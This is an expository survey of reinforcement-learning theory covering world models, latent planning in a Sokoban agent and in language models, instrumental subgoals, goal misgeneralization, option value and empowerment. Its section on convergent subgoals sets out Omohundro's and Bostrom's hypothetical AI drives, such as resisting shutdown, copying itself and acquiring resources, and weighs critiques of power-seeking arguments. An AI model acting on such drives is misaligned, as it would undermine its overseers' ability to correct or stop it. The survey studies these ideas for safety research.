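The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, because the proof depends on the agent being able to return to s and try again. It therefore does not cover environments with irreversible choices, where short-sightedness does the most lasting damage. Examples are the take-or-wait fork from the previous section and any environment with a terminal state, such as one that represents shutdown.

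The theorem requires a low failure rate on every goal, but its proof uses only a small family of goals for each transition. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents that did not meet this requirement. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every goal depth the agents failed completely on some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank with goal depth at about the rate in the theorem.

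*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully see. For agents that randomise, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, and the bound is looser. In the example above, with 50 tries, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

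Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is limited because the goals still refer to the true states, even if the agent cannot tell them apart. In the extreme case where every state looks the same to the agent, it can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Wandering at random is good enough after the first step, because the goals have no time limit and the agent will eventually return to s. Only the opening bet requires knowledge of the probabilities. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in this case could be optimal without knowing the probabilities at all. Cifuentes also suspects that a penalty for taking too long could make the result false.

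*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. It proves that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses only by its current state and goal will fail at some deep enough goal at a rate above δ. This undercuts the idea that goals of unlimited depth would reveal a perfect model, since few real agents could keep their failure rate below a fixed limit at every depth. The result also fits how agents succeed in practice. An agent that shops online may need an accurate model of logging in and submitting the order, but it can be quite wrong about pages it never visits.

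Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals built around a transition, with a failure rate below one half, they bound the error for that transition alone:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In the same example, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.04. The second term does not shrink as goals get deeper, so an agent that makes mistakes never gets a perfect score. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent against it, so it is a tool for testers who already know the environment.

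### A Sokoban player that learned to plan

To find out whether an agent plans, researchers have to look at how it reaches its choices. Bush and colleagues did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban therefore requires foresight and lies outside the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

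The agent is a type of neural network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no explicit world model. Its memory has a position for each square of the board, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before every move. Agents of this type had beaten MuZero at Sokoban and had played better with extra time to compute, which suggested planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

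Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate these plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

For the first condition, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto a given square and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square and in which direction. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters and used only the activity at one square's position in the agent's memory. They did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself, so most of the information came from the agent's own processing. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected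 routes from boxes to targets.

The evidence for the second condition comes mainly from watching these routes develop. The agent extended them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some games it started with an obvious route and replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. In others it changed which box should go to which target.

Experiments with extra thinking time support the same interpretation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the routes that the probes read from its memory predicted its later actions steadily better. The researchers also examined the agent at intervals during the first 50 million steps of its training. It began to solve more puzzles with extra time only once the probes could read its plans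 well.

They tested the third condition by changing the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers then altered its memory using the vectors that the probes had learned. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and marked the start of the long route with the direction to take. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also altered the memory using random vectors of similar size.

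| Part of the network changed | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between random probes. The gap is also modest for box routes in the first layer, but both gaps are large in the third. The agent followed the new plan for the rest of the puzzle, which would be hard to explain if the routes were a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network.

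Several other results would have counted against planning. If probes given only the board had done equally well, the probes themselves might have been computing the routes. If random changes had redirected the agent as often as the deliberate ones, the routes would have had no special role in steering it. Extra time might also have changed the plans without improving them.

The evidence for the evaluation condition is the weakest, because it consists largely of selected examples. The network might have learned to extend routes along open squares from boxes and targets without comparing where different routes lead. If a systematic count showed that the agent abandoned routes that would trap a box no more often than routes that would work, the planning interpretation would be doubtful. However, Bush and colleagues report that the agent changed its plans in unfamiliar levels where walls appeared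 and disappeared, which fits evaluation better than a fixed habit.

The network's design may also have helped, since its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban player with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether any general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

### Looking ahead inside language models

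A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each token becomes part of the text the model has to continue, so an early choice can make a good ending easy or impossible. Some models write out a plan first. Researchers have also looked for *latent planning*, which takes place in a model's internal activity and is not written out in the text.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also cause it to write earlier text that prepares for the word. Predicting the later word from the model's activity is not enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead but does not need a plan.

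In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model completes a sentence about someone who handles financial records. The expected answer is "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct.

They found features inside the models that represented "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Making them five times stronger greatly improved the chance of "an" in cases where a model had failed to write it. Neither change much affected "a", which is far more common and can be a model's default choice. This is planning by their definition, although it reaches only one or two words ahead.

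Writing a rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme at the end of the second line and shaped the words leading up to it.

The Qwen-3 models did much less to build a line towards its rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words before the rhyme suited the new sound no better than the original words had, so the models retained the rhyming sound without using it to choose the words leading up to the rhyme.

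*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can mislead by detecting information that has little effect on what a model writes. In large models from three families, probes could read information about the rhyme in a poem's second line from the model's internal state at the line break before it. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

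Those two models changed their rhyme when Ma and Rui instead altered the state at the last word of the first line. They seem to look back at that word when they need a rhyme, and they don't use the information at the line break. Changing the plan in the Sokoban agent's memory did change what it did, so it passed the kind of test that these models failed.

How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's early computation was informative mainly about the next few tokens in invented grammars, but stayed informative much further ahead in path-finding problems. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that signs of later tokens in Llama and Qwen models fade quickly with distance but grow stronger as the model's own output accumulates. Both papers measure how well internal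 activity predicts later text, so their findings could reflect information the model doesn't use, as at the line break. In the second paper, the signs may also grow stronger simply because the accumulated text leaves fewer ways to continue.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual training of language models puts little pressure on them to plan. The model predicts each next token of a text that someone else has written. If it wrongly predicts "a" instead of "an", it is still given "an" before it predicts the next token, so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to look ahead.

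The models in these experiments are also much less capable than the best current ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that latent planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so stronger models may look further ahead.

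## Instrumental subgoals

An agent with foresight often pursues things that bring no reward in themselves. In one of the opening examples in Sutton and Barto's textbook, Phil makes breakfast. He walks to the cupboard to get the cereal and picks up a spoon to eat it with. Sutton and Barto describe the routine as a web of goals and subgoals that ultimately serves nourishment. The spoon is an *instrumental subgoal*, something Phil pursues because it helps him achieve a further goal.

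### How a key gets its value

A subgoal does not need its own reward. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a key two steps to its left and a locked chest three steps to its right. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and there are no other rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the chest gets a return of 0, while one that fetches the key first opens the chest on its seventh step and gets a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

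When the agent picks up the key, the chest is five steps away and the value of the agent's state is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If the agent stood on the same square and no key were available, the value would be 0. The key is therefore worth 0.66 at that point, although it is not part of the reward function. The Bellman optimality equation carries value back from the chest to the key.

The value of a means depends on what the agent can still use it for. A second key would be worth nothing, because there is only one chest, and taking two extra steps to get it would cut the return from 0.53 to 0.43.

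### Helping, steering and representing

People who say that an agent has a subgoal may mean that reaching some state would help it, that its policy steers it towards that state, or that it represents the state as a goal. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Whether a state would help an agent depends on the environment and the reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Such a program would not pursue the resignation.

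Whether an agent steers towards a state depends on its behaviour, but regularly ending up in that state isn't enough, because the state might be a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob knows that the fire will destroy the car, but that is not why he lights it.

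Ward and colleagues propose a test for telling the two apart. Suppose some other action were also guaranteed to produce a particular outcome of the agent's action. If that other action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent acted in order to bring the outcome about. Bob would have had no reason to light the fire if he had been sure of getting the money anyway, but he would still have lit it if he had been sure only that the car would be destroyed.

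The agent in the corridor passes the test for the key. If the key were guaranteed, walking straight to the chest would return 0.81, more than the 0.53 from fetching the key first. If fetching the key also leaves footprints on the left side of the corridor, the agent fails the test for the footprints, because even if they were guaranteed, walking straight to the chest without the key would return 0. When an agent has several reasons and none would be enough alone, Ward and colleagues apply the test to the smallest set of outcomes that together pass it.

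Researchers can also run the test on behaviour alone, by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model answered the question about aspirin. Under this test, getting help to the user was a reason for the model's first answer.

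The behavioural test can misidentify an agent's reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, this result implies that the model had translated the text to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Ward and colleagues prove that the test always matches the agent's actual reasons when the agent is optimal under every such change and switches policy only for a strict gain.

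Neither version of the test shows how the agent represents anything. A Q-learner in the corridor turns left because the stored number for that move is larger, and nothing in its table marks the key as a target. The Sokoban player's memory, by contrast, held routes that researchers could read and alter. Language models sometimes write their subgoals down. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana" and told it that the user would first have to say "monkey". In its written reasoning, the model described getting the user to say "monkey" as the first step towards its goal.

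### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a formal definition of when an agent can gain or lose by influencing something. Their model has one decision D, which can be the choice of a whole policy, and a utility U, which can be the return. Other variables, such as X, may lie between them. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives:

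E[U with X set to X_d | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. The left side is thus the utility the agent would get if it kept its actual decision but X had the value X_d.

In the corridor, the optimal decision is to fetch the key, which gives a utility of 0.53. Let X be whether the agent holds a key at the chest, and let d be walking straight there. Under d, the agent would have no key. If it made the detour but arrived without a key, its utility would be 0 instead of 0.53, so it has an incentive on the key. It has no incentive on the footprints because they don't affect utility.

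Everitt and colleagues also prove that a causal diagram alone can rule out such incentives. An incentive on a variable X is possible only if a chain of causal arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. If there is such a chain, at least one assignment of probabilities and utilities to the diagram produces the incentive, but not every assignment does.

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the system may gain by changing opinions. It might show posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. A proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, though the posts may still change them as a side effect.

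Ward and colleagues' test identifies an agent's reasons more precisely than this definition does. For example, fetching the key delays the agent's arrival at the chest by four steps, and if it had the key without the delay, it would get 0.81 instead of 0.53. By the definition, the agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on its arrival time. But it does not fetch the key in order to be late, and lateness fails Ward and colleagues' test, because a guaranteed delay would not make the direct route any better. An instrumental control incentive on a variable means that the decision affects utility through that variable, for better or worse. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the diagram alone cannot show how strong an incentive is.

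### Bottlenecks and skills

Engineers sometimes give an agent subgoals on purpose, because subgoals make long tasks easier to learn and plan. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) sets out the standard way to do this. A *skill*, which the paper calls an "option", has three parts: a set of states where it can start, a policy, and a rule for when to stop. A skill for opening doors might start wherever there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop when the door is open. The agent can then choose "open the door" as if it were a single action.

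To train a skill, the designer assigns a value to each state where the skill may stop. In a building with four rooms, Sutton, Precup and Singh assigned 1 to each skill's target hallway, and 0 to the room's other hallway and to everything outside the room. The agent then learned eight hallway skills using Q-learning while moving at random. With no other reward and no final goal, the hallways were explicit targets before they were useful for anything. Sutton, Precup and Singh leave open where subgoals should come from.

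*Bottlenecks*, states that many routes must pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms, are a common choice of subgoal. But an agent can lose more reward on the way to a bottleneck than it gains by getting there. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) describes a world of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. The direct route to the hallway crosses an area where every step gives a reward of −1, and a longer route avoids it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best path has a return of about 0.84.

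They compared two skills for reaching the hallway. The first took the shortest path, straight through the costly area. The second counted the original rewards along the way and added a bonus for stopping in the hallway, so it went around the costly area. Planning with the second skill was much faster than planning with single moves alone. Planning with the first was slower, possibly because the shortest path was rarely part of a good plan.

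The bonus also matters. Sutton, Machado and colleagues explain that if each stopping state were valued at exactly its worth for the whole task, learning the skill would amount to solving the whole task again. A useful subgoal is therefore a simplification that overstates the worth of one state, and it can mislead an agent when circumstances change.

### Subgoals that serve many goals

A *convergent* instrumental subgoal is one that serves a wide range of final goals, so someone could expect an agent to pursue it without knowing the agent's final goal. Acquiring money, electricity or time is convergent because these help with many goals, while acquiring a key helps only an agent that has something to unlock.

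In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to develop instrumental subgoals. He began with the example of a robot designed only to play chess. Without special precautions, he claimed, it would resist being switched off, try to copy itself to other machines and acquire resources. It would need no malice or wish to live to do these things, because they would help it keep playing chess, which it couldn't do if switched off. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it.

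Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

| What the agent would secure | Omohundro | Bostrom | Why it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its existence | Self-protection | Self-preservation | It can do more for its goal if it is still there to act |
| Its present goal | Preserving its utility function | Goal-content integrity | Its later self will act on whatever goal it has then |
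| Better decisions | Self-improvement and rationality | Cognitive enhancement | It will choose better means |
| Better methods | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection | It will get more from the same inputs |
| Resources | Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition | Most projects need matter and energy |
| An honest score | Preventing counterfeit utility | Not listed | Faking success does not achieve the goal |

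Both arguments infer what an agent has reason to do from its goal, and neither rests on experiments. Bostrom limited his claim to a wide range of goals and situations, so it allows exceptions. For example, an agent whose goal is to finish one job and then shut down has little reason to survive after the job is done. He also warned that these reasons do not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, since it may find ways to achieve its goal that nobody has thought of.

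### Three claims in one thesis

Bostrom's thesis is that certain things would raise the chances of achieving many different goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the word "implying" hides a step, and that the case for catastrophe needs another step after it. He separates three claims:

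- *Goal Realization*: some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Something can help with many of an agent's goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

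In the corridor, an action can also help the agent reach a goal without being worth taking. Suppose that taking the key has a reward of −0.6, perhaps because it belongs to someone else. The key still raises the chance of opening the chest from 0 to 1. But the penalty arrives on the second step, so it is discounted to −0.54. This brings the return from fetching the key to just below zero, so the agent does better to leave it alone.

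"The goal" could instead mean everything the agent's reward counts, including penalties. An optimal agent would then pursue whatever raises its return on balance, so the second claim is easy to derive. But the first becomes much harder to establish, since gaining resources or surviving would have to raise return on balance under a wide range of reward functions. Thorstad also notes that many arguments for the second claim assume that AI systems are well described as optimising a goal at all, which may not be obvious.

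The third claim is about how far an agent will pursue a subgoal. The agent in the corridor has no use for a second key. Most people want to be paid, but few would commit serious crimes for money, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad adds that this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

Defenders of the catastrophic claim can answer that a badly designed AI system might lack these scruples. Thorstad accepts that AI systems may be misaligned to some extent, but some misalignment is harmless, as in a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The catastrophic claim requires systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that care enough about something else to outweigh it. The usefulness of power does not show that developers will build and deploy such systems.

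In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) also questions the first claim, arguing that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On a probabilistic account, something promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely. On an account based on fit, roughly, it promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the goal describes. These accounts can differ in the corridor example. Picking up the key makes the agent more likely to open the chest, but it leaves the chest shut, so the world may be no closer to what the goal describes.

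A probabilistic account also needs a baseline, because a second key raises the chance of success compared with having no key but not compared with having one. Sharadin concludes that neither account supports the frightening versions of the argument, and that accepting either one undermines them. Reinforcement learning has its own measure, which is how much difference a means makes to the best obtainable return. This measure is precise for a given reward function and alternative, but it doesn't settle which rewards and alternatives "many" should cover.

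### When a means becomes an end

Unlike the agent described so far, trained agents sometimes pursue a means further than is useful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it touched, opening a chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful.

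Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the picture of its own keys in the corner of the screen, leaving chests unopened.

Their explanation is that keys were a good stand-in for reward during training. Keys limited how many chests the agent could open, and the agent came across keys more often than rewards. A policy of collecting every key and occasionally visiting a chest scored well, and training did not penalise collecting too many keys.

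Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, a term that Rohin Shah proposed. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another case, in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A shield destroys a monster that runs into it, so a long game can reach a point where no monsters are left. An agent trained on games of 25 steps gathered more shields and fewer apples than one trained on games of 200 steps. Training on games of 100 steps, which were long enough for the agent to meet situations without monsters, almost removed the difference.

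The experiment shows that the first agent's policy steered towards surplus keys even though they did not help. It does not show how the agent represented the keys, so it does not establish that the agent wanted them for their own sake. The network may have learned that a key raises the expected return, which was true in every maze it had trained on, without learning to account for how many chests were left. Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and that their work does not demonstrate an agent that performs optimisation internally.

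Later work measured how much varied training prevents the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and tested agents with 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of key-rich mazes in training. With standard training, agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the mazes were key-rich. In a simpler task, where a mouse had to learn to seek cheese rather than the dish the cheese usually sat on, it was enough to separate the two in 1% of the mazes.

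They also tried methods that choose training mazes by *regret*, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in a key-rich maze, so these methods should find such mazes and use them more often. When a program calculated the best possible return exactly, the most flexible method worked at every nonzero share of key-rich mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

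The same method did worse than standard training when it estimated the best possible return from the agent's own best attempt. Chests are scarce in key-rich mazes, so the agent rarely did well there by chance, and the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The method also needs key-rich training mazes with a correct reward.

Thorstad doubts that such failures will carry over to systems with much broader training. When he suggested hoarding keys to GPT-4o, the model replied that this would be counterproductive. That is weak evidence, because describing the right goal in a conversation is different from pursuing it in a maze. The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues support his view better, since agents learned to open chests once enough of their training required it. But a small amount of variety was not enough, and a developer may not know in advance which situations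 are missing from training.

These cases also limit what we can predict using the argument from usefulness. An agent that collects keys only to open chests has a reason to stop when it has enough, unlike one that collects them regardless of need. In the mazes, agents that kept collecting keys wasted some steps and left a few chests unopened as a result.

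## What it is worth to keep options open

An agent that knows there is only one chest gains nothing from a second key, but if it did not know how many chests lay ahead, the key might be worth a detour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, includes keeping one's options open among the convergent instrumental subgoals that others have proposed. But an agent that can eventually take only one option needs a reason to give up anything to keep the others available.

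An agent may have reason to keep its options open because it expects to learn more before it has to choose, or because it is unsure what it will want by then. In other cases the agent knows its situation and its goal, and only an observer is unsure of the goal. The observer may be right to predict that the agent will go where there are more options, but the observer's uncertainty gives the agent no reason to give up reward for them.

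An agent with no uncertainty values a set of options as much as the best one in it. If it knows that one option is worth 0.8 and another 0.3, it loses nothing by giving up the second, and adding a third helps only if that option is worth more than 0.8.

### Learning before an irreversible choice

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices, such as building on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods.

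Suppose a landowner can develop a forest now or decide next year. Developing now brings a profit of 1 this year. Next year the development will be worth either 10 or, because of environmental damage, −8, with equal probability. Leaving the forest alone is worth 0 each year.

If the owner will learn nothing in the meantime, developing now is better, because it gives an expected total of 1 + 1 = 2, while waiting a year and then developing is worth only 1. But if the owner will find out next year which value is true, waiting is worth 5, because the owner will develop only if the value is 10.

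*Quasi-option value* is what the chance to learn adds to the value of waiting:

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are next year's benefits from developing and from preserving. In the example, the quasi-option value is 5 − 1 = 4, so the owner should wait unless developing now would bring a profit of more than 4 this year. Fisher stresses that this value is never negative and does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

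The OECD names three ingredients of quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the owner could restore the forest for free, for example, developing now would earn the profit of 1 and still leave next year's choice open, so waiting would gain nothing. Fisher adds that the option to postpone has value only because the owner learns by waiting, and the information only because the owner can still act on it.

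A reinforcement learner that maximises its return needs no separate preference for keeping options of this kind open. The Bellman optimality equation already includes their value. In that equation, the agent chooses its best action after seeing which state it has reached, so the equation averages over maxima, as in the first term of the formula above. A designer who added a bonus for open options would count their value twice.

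### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved a related theorem in 1967. An agent that maximises expected utility never lowers its expected utility by getting free information before it decides.

Suppose the landowner has to make next year's decision without knowing the true value, but can get a free survey that is right 80% of the time. After a favourable survey, developing has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. After an unfavourable one, it is −4.4, so the owner leaves the forest alone and gets 0. The two results are equally likely, so the survey raises the expected value of the decision from 1 to 3.2. A survey that was right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because developing would have a slightly positive expected value even after an unfavourable result and the owner would develop either way.

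For the proof, let f(j, k) be the probability of survey result k times the expected utility of act j given that result. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left, the agent picks the best act after seeing the result, while on the right it has to pick one act for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed agent can still choose the same act every time. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's argument in a 1954 book by Leonard Savage, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

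Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the conditions the proof depends on. Getting the information must not change the options or what they are worth. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. The agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities in the standard way and then choose the best act. A gambler who tends to bet recklessly after hearing a tip, for example, may be better off not hearing it.

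The theorem also fails in *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent treats its own acts as evidence about the world. Suppose a closed box contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. An evidential agent refuses a free look inside the box because it knows that after looking it would take the $1,000 too, which would be evidence that the box was empty.

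*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes other exceptions. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may not want to learn who the villain is before choosing. In another case, a predictor has put $2 in a white box if it expected the agent not to look out of the window before choosing, and $1 in a black box if it expected the agent to look. An agent that thinks the two predictions equally likely can take the white box without looking and expect $1. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor foresaw this, so it will take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by its original odds. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs.

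None of these exceptions applies to an agent that has precise beliefs, knows it will choose well, and can look without any effect except to inform itself. Such an agent gains from free information whenever the result might change its choice.

### Unsure what it will want

A traveller books dinner a month ahead without knowing whether she will want fish or curry. The dish she wants that night will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. If she is equally likely to want either, a restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 on average, and a restaurant that serves both is worth 10. Although she will eat only one dish, she should pay up to 3 extra for the restaurant that serves both.

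Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among sets of this kind. His theorem covers people who never rank a set below one of its subsets, but who may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Someone who knew what she would want could not have that strict preference, because the combined set would be worth the same to her as the better of the two. The theorem represents such choices as if the person were uncertain about her future tastes. The choices alone do not show that she is, because the traveller would book the same restaurant if she knew her tastes but had doubts about the fish.

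A household robot that will receive its instructions in the morning has a similar reason to charge its battery overnight. A standard reinforcement-learning agent lacks this reason because its reward function is fixed. Even an agent that expects its goal to change has this reason to keep its options open only if it already cares about achieving the later goal, as the traveller cares about enjoying her dinner. If it cares only about its present goal, it may prefer to leave its later self fewer options.

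### When only the observer is uncertain

Suppose an agent can pick one of n outcomes, whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest value is below x with probability xⁿ, so its average is n/(n + 1).

| Number of options | Average value of the best | Chance that one more would be the best | Average gain from one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.167 |
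| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/11 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 1/101 | 0.0001 |

To an agent that will learn the values before it chooses, a second option is worth 0.167, but an eleventh is worth less than 0.008. How fast the gain shrinks depends on the assumptions. If the values followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has no upper limit, the eleventh option would add about 0.09. If the values were not independent, extra options could add much less; for example, ten copies of the same outcome are worth no more than one.

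Now suppose the agent already knows the values and only the observer does not. The numbers in the table stay the same, but they are now averages over all the agents the observer might be watching. Any particular agent gains from an eleventh option only if that option is the best of the eleven, and the agent knows whether it is.

Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of ten. An observer who doesn't know the agent's preferences should put the odds at 10 to 1 that it will take the second door, because the best outcome is probably behind it. But an agent that takes the second door does so to reach one outcome. If someone removed the other nine, it would still choose that door, and it would give up nothing to get them back.

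Turner and colleagues' POWER measure also averages over many possible goals. Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries in decision trees using randomly generated goals, which represent ignorance about what an agent ultimately wants. Predictions made this way depend on the assumption that the agent's actual goal resembles a random draw. Training does not pick goals at random, so this assumption needs separate support.

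### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of an agent's options that does not refer to goals. They started from the idea that animals and people tend to seek situations with more options. In the board game Othello, for example, a player with more available moves is better off on average. But counting actions is not enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several.

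They define empowerment as the most information that an agent's next n actions can carry about the state it senses afterwards:

empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all probability distributions of action sequences

Aⁿ is the sequence of actions, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits someone would learn about the actions by seeing only the later state. The maximum measures how much the agent could influence what it senses, whatever it actually does.

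Suppose an agent in a corridor of five squares can move left, move right or stay. Moving into a wall leaves it where it is. It has nine possible two-step action sequences wherever it starts.

| Starting point | Action sequences | Squares it can reach | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the corridor | 9 | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 |
| End of the corridor | 9 | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| A locked cell with one square | 9 | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 |

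Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction, *Empowerment*, that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart. It therefore ranks starting points in the same order as a count of those states. In their maze of 100 squares, empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable squares.

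When actions have random outcomes, an agent's empowerment can be lower than the number of states it can reach would suggest. Suppose an agent can try to go left or right, but ends up on the wrong side 10% of the time. It can reach two states, so its empowerment would be 1 bit if its actions were reliable, but with these errors it is only 0.53 bits. If the agent ended up on the wrong side half the time, it could still reach both states, but its empowerment would be 0.

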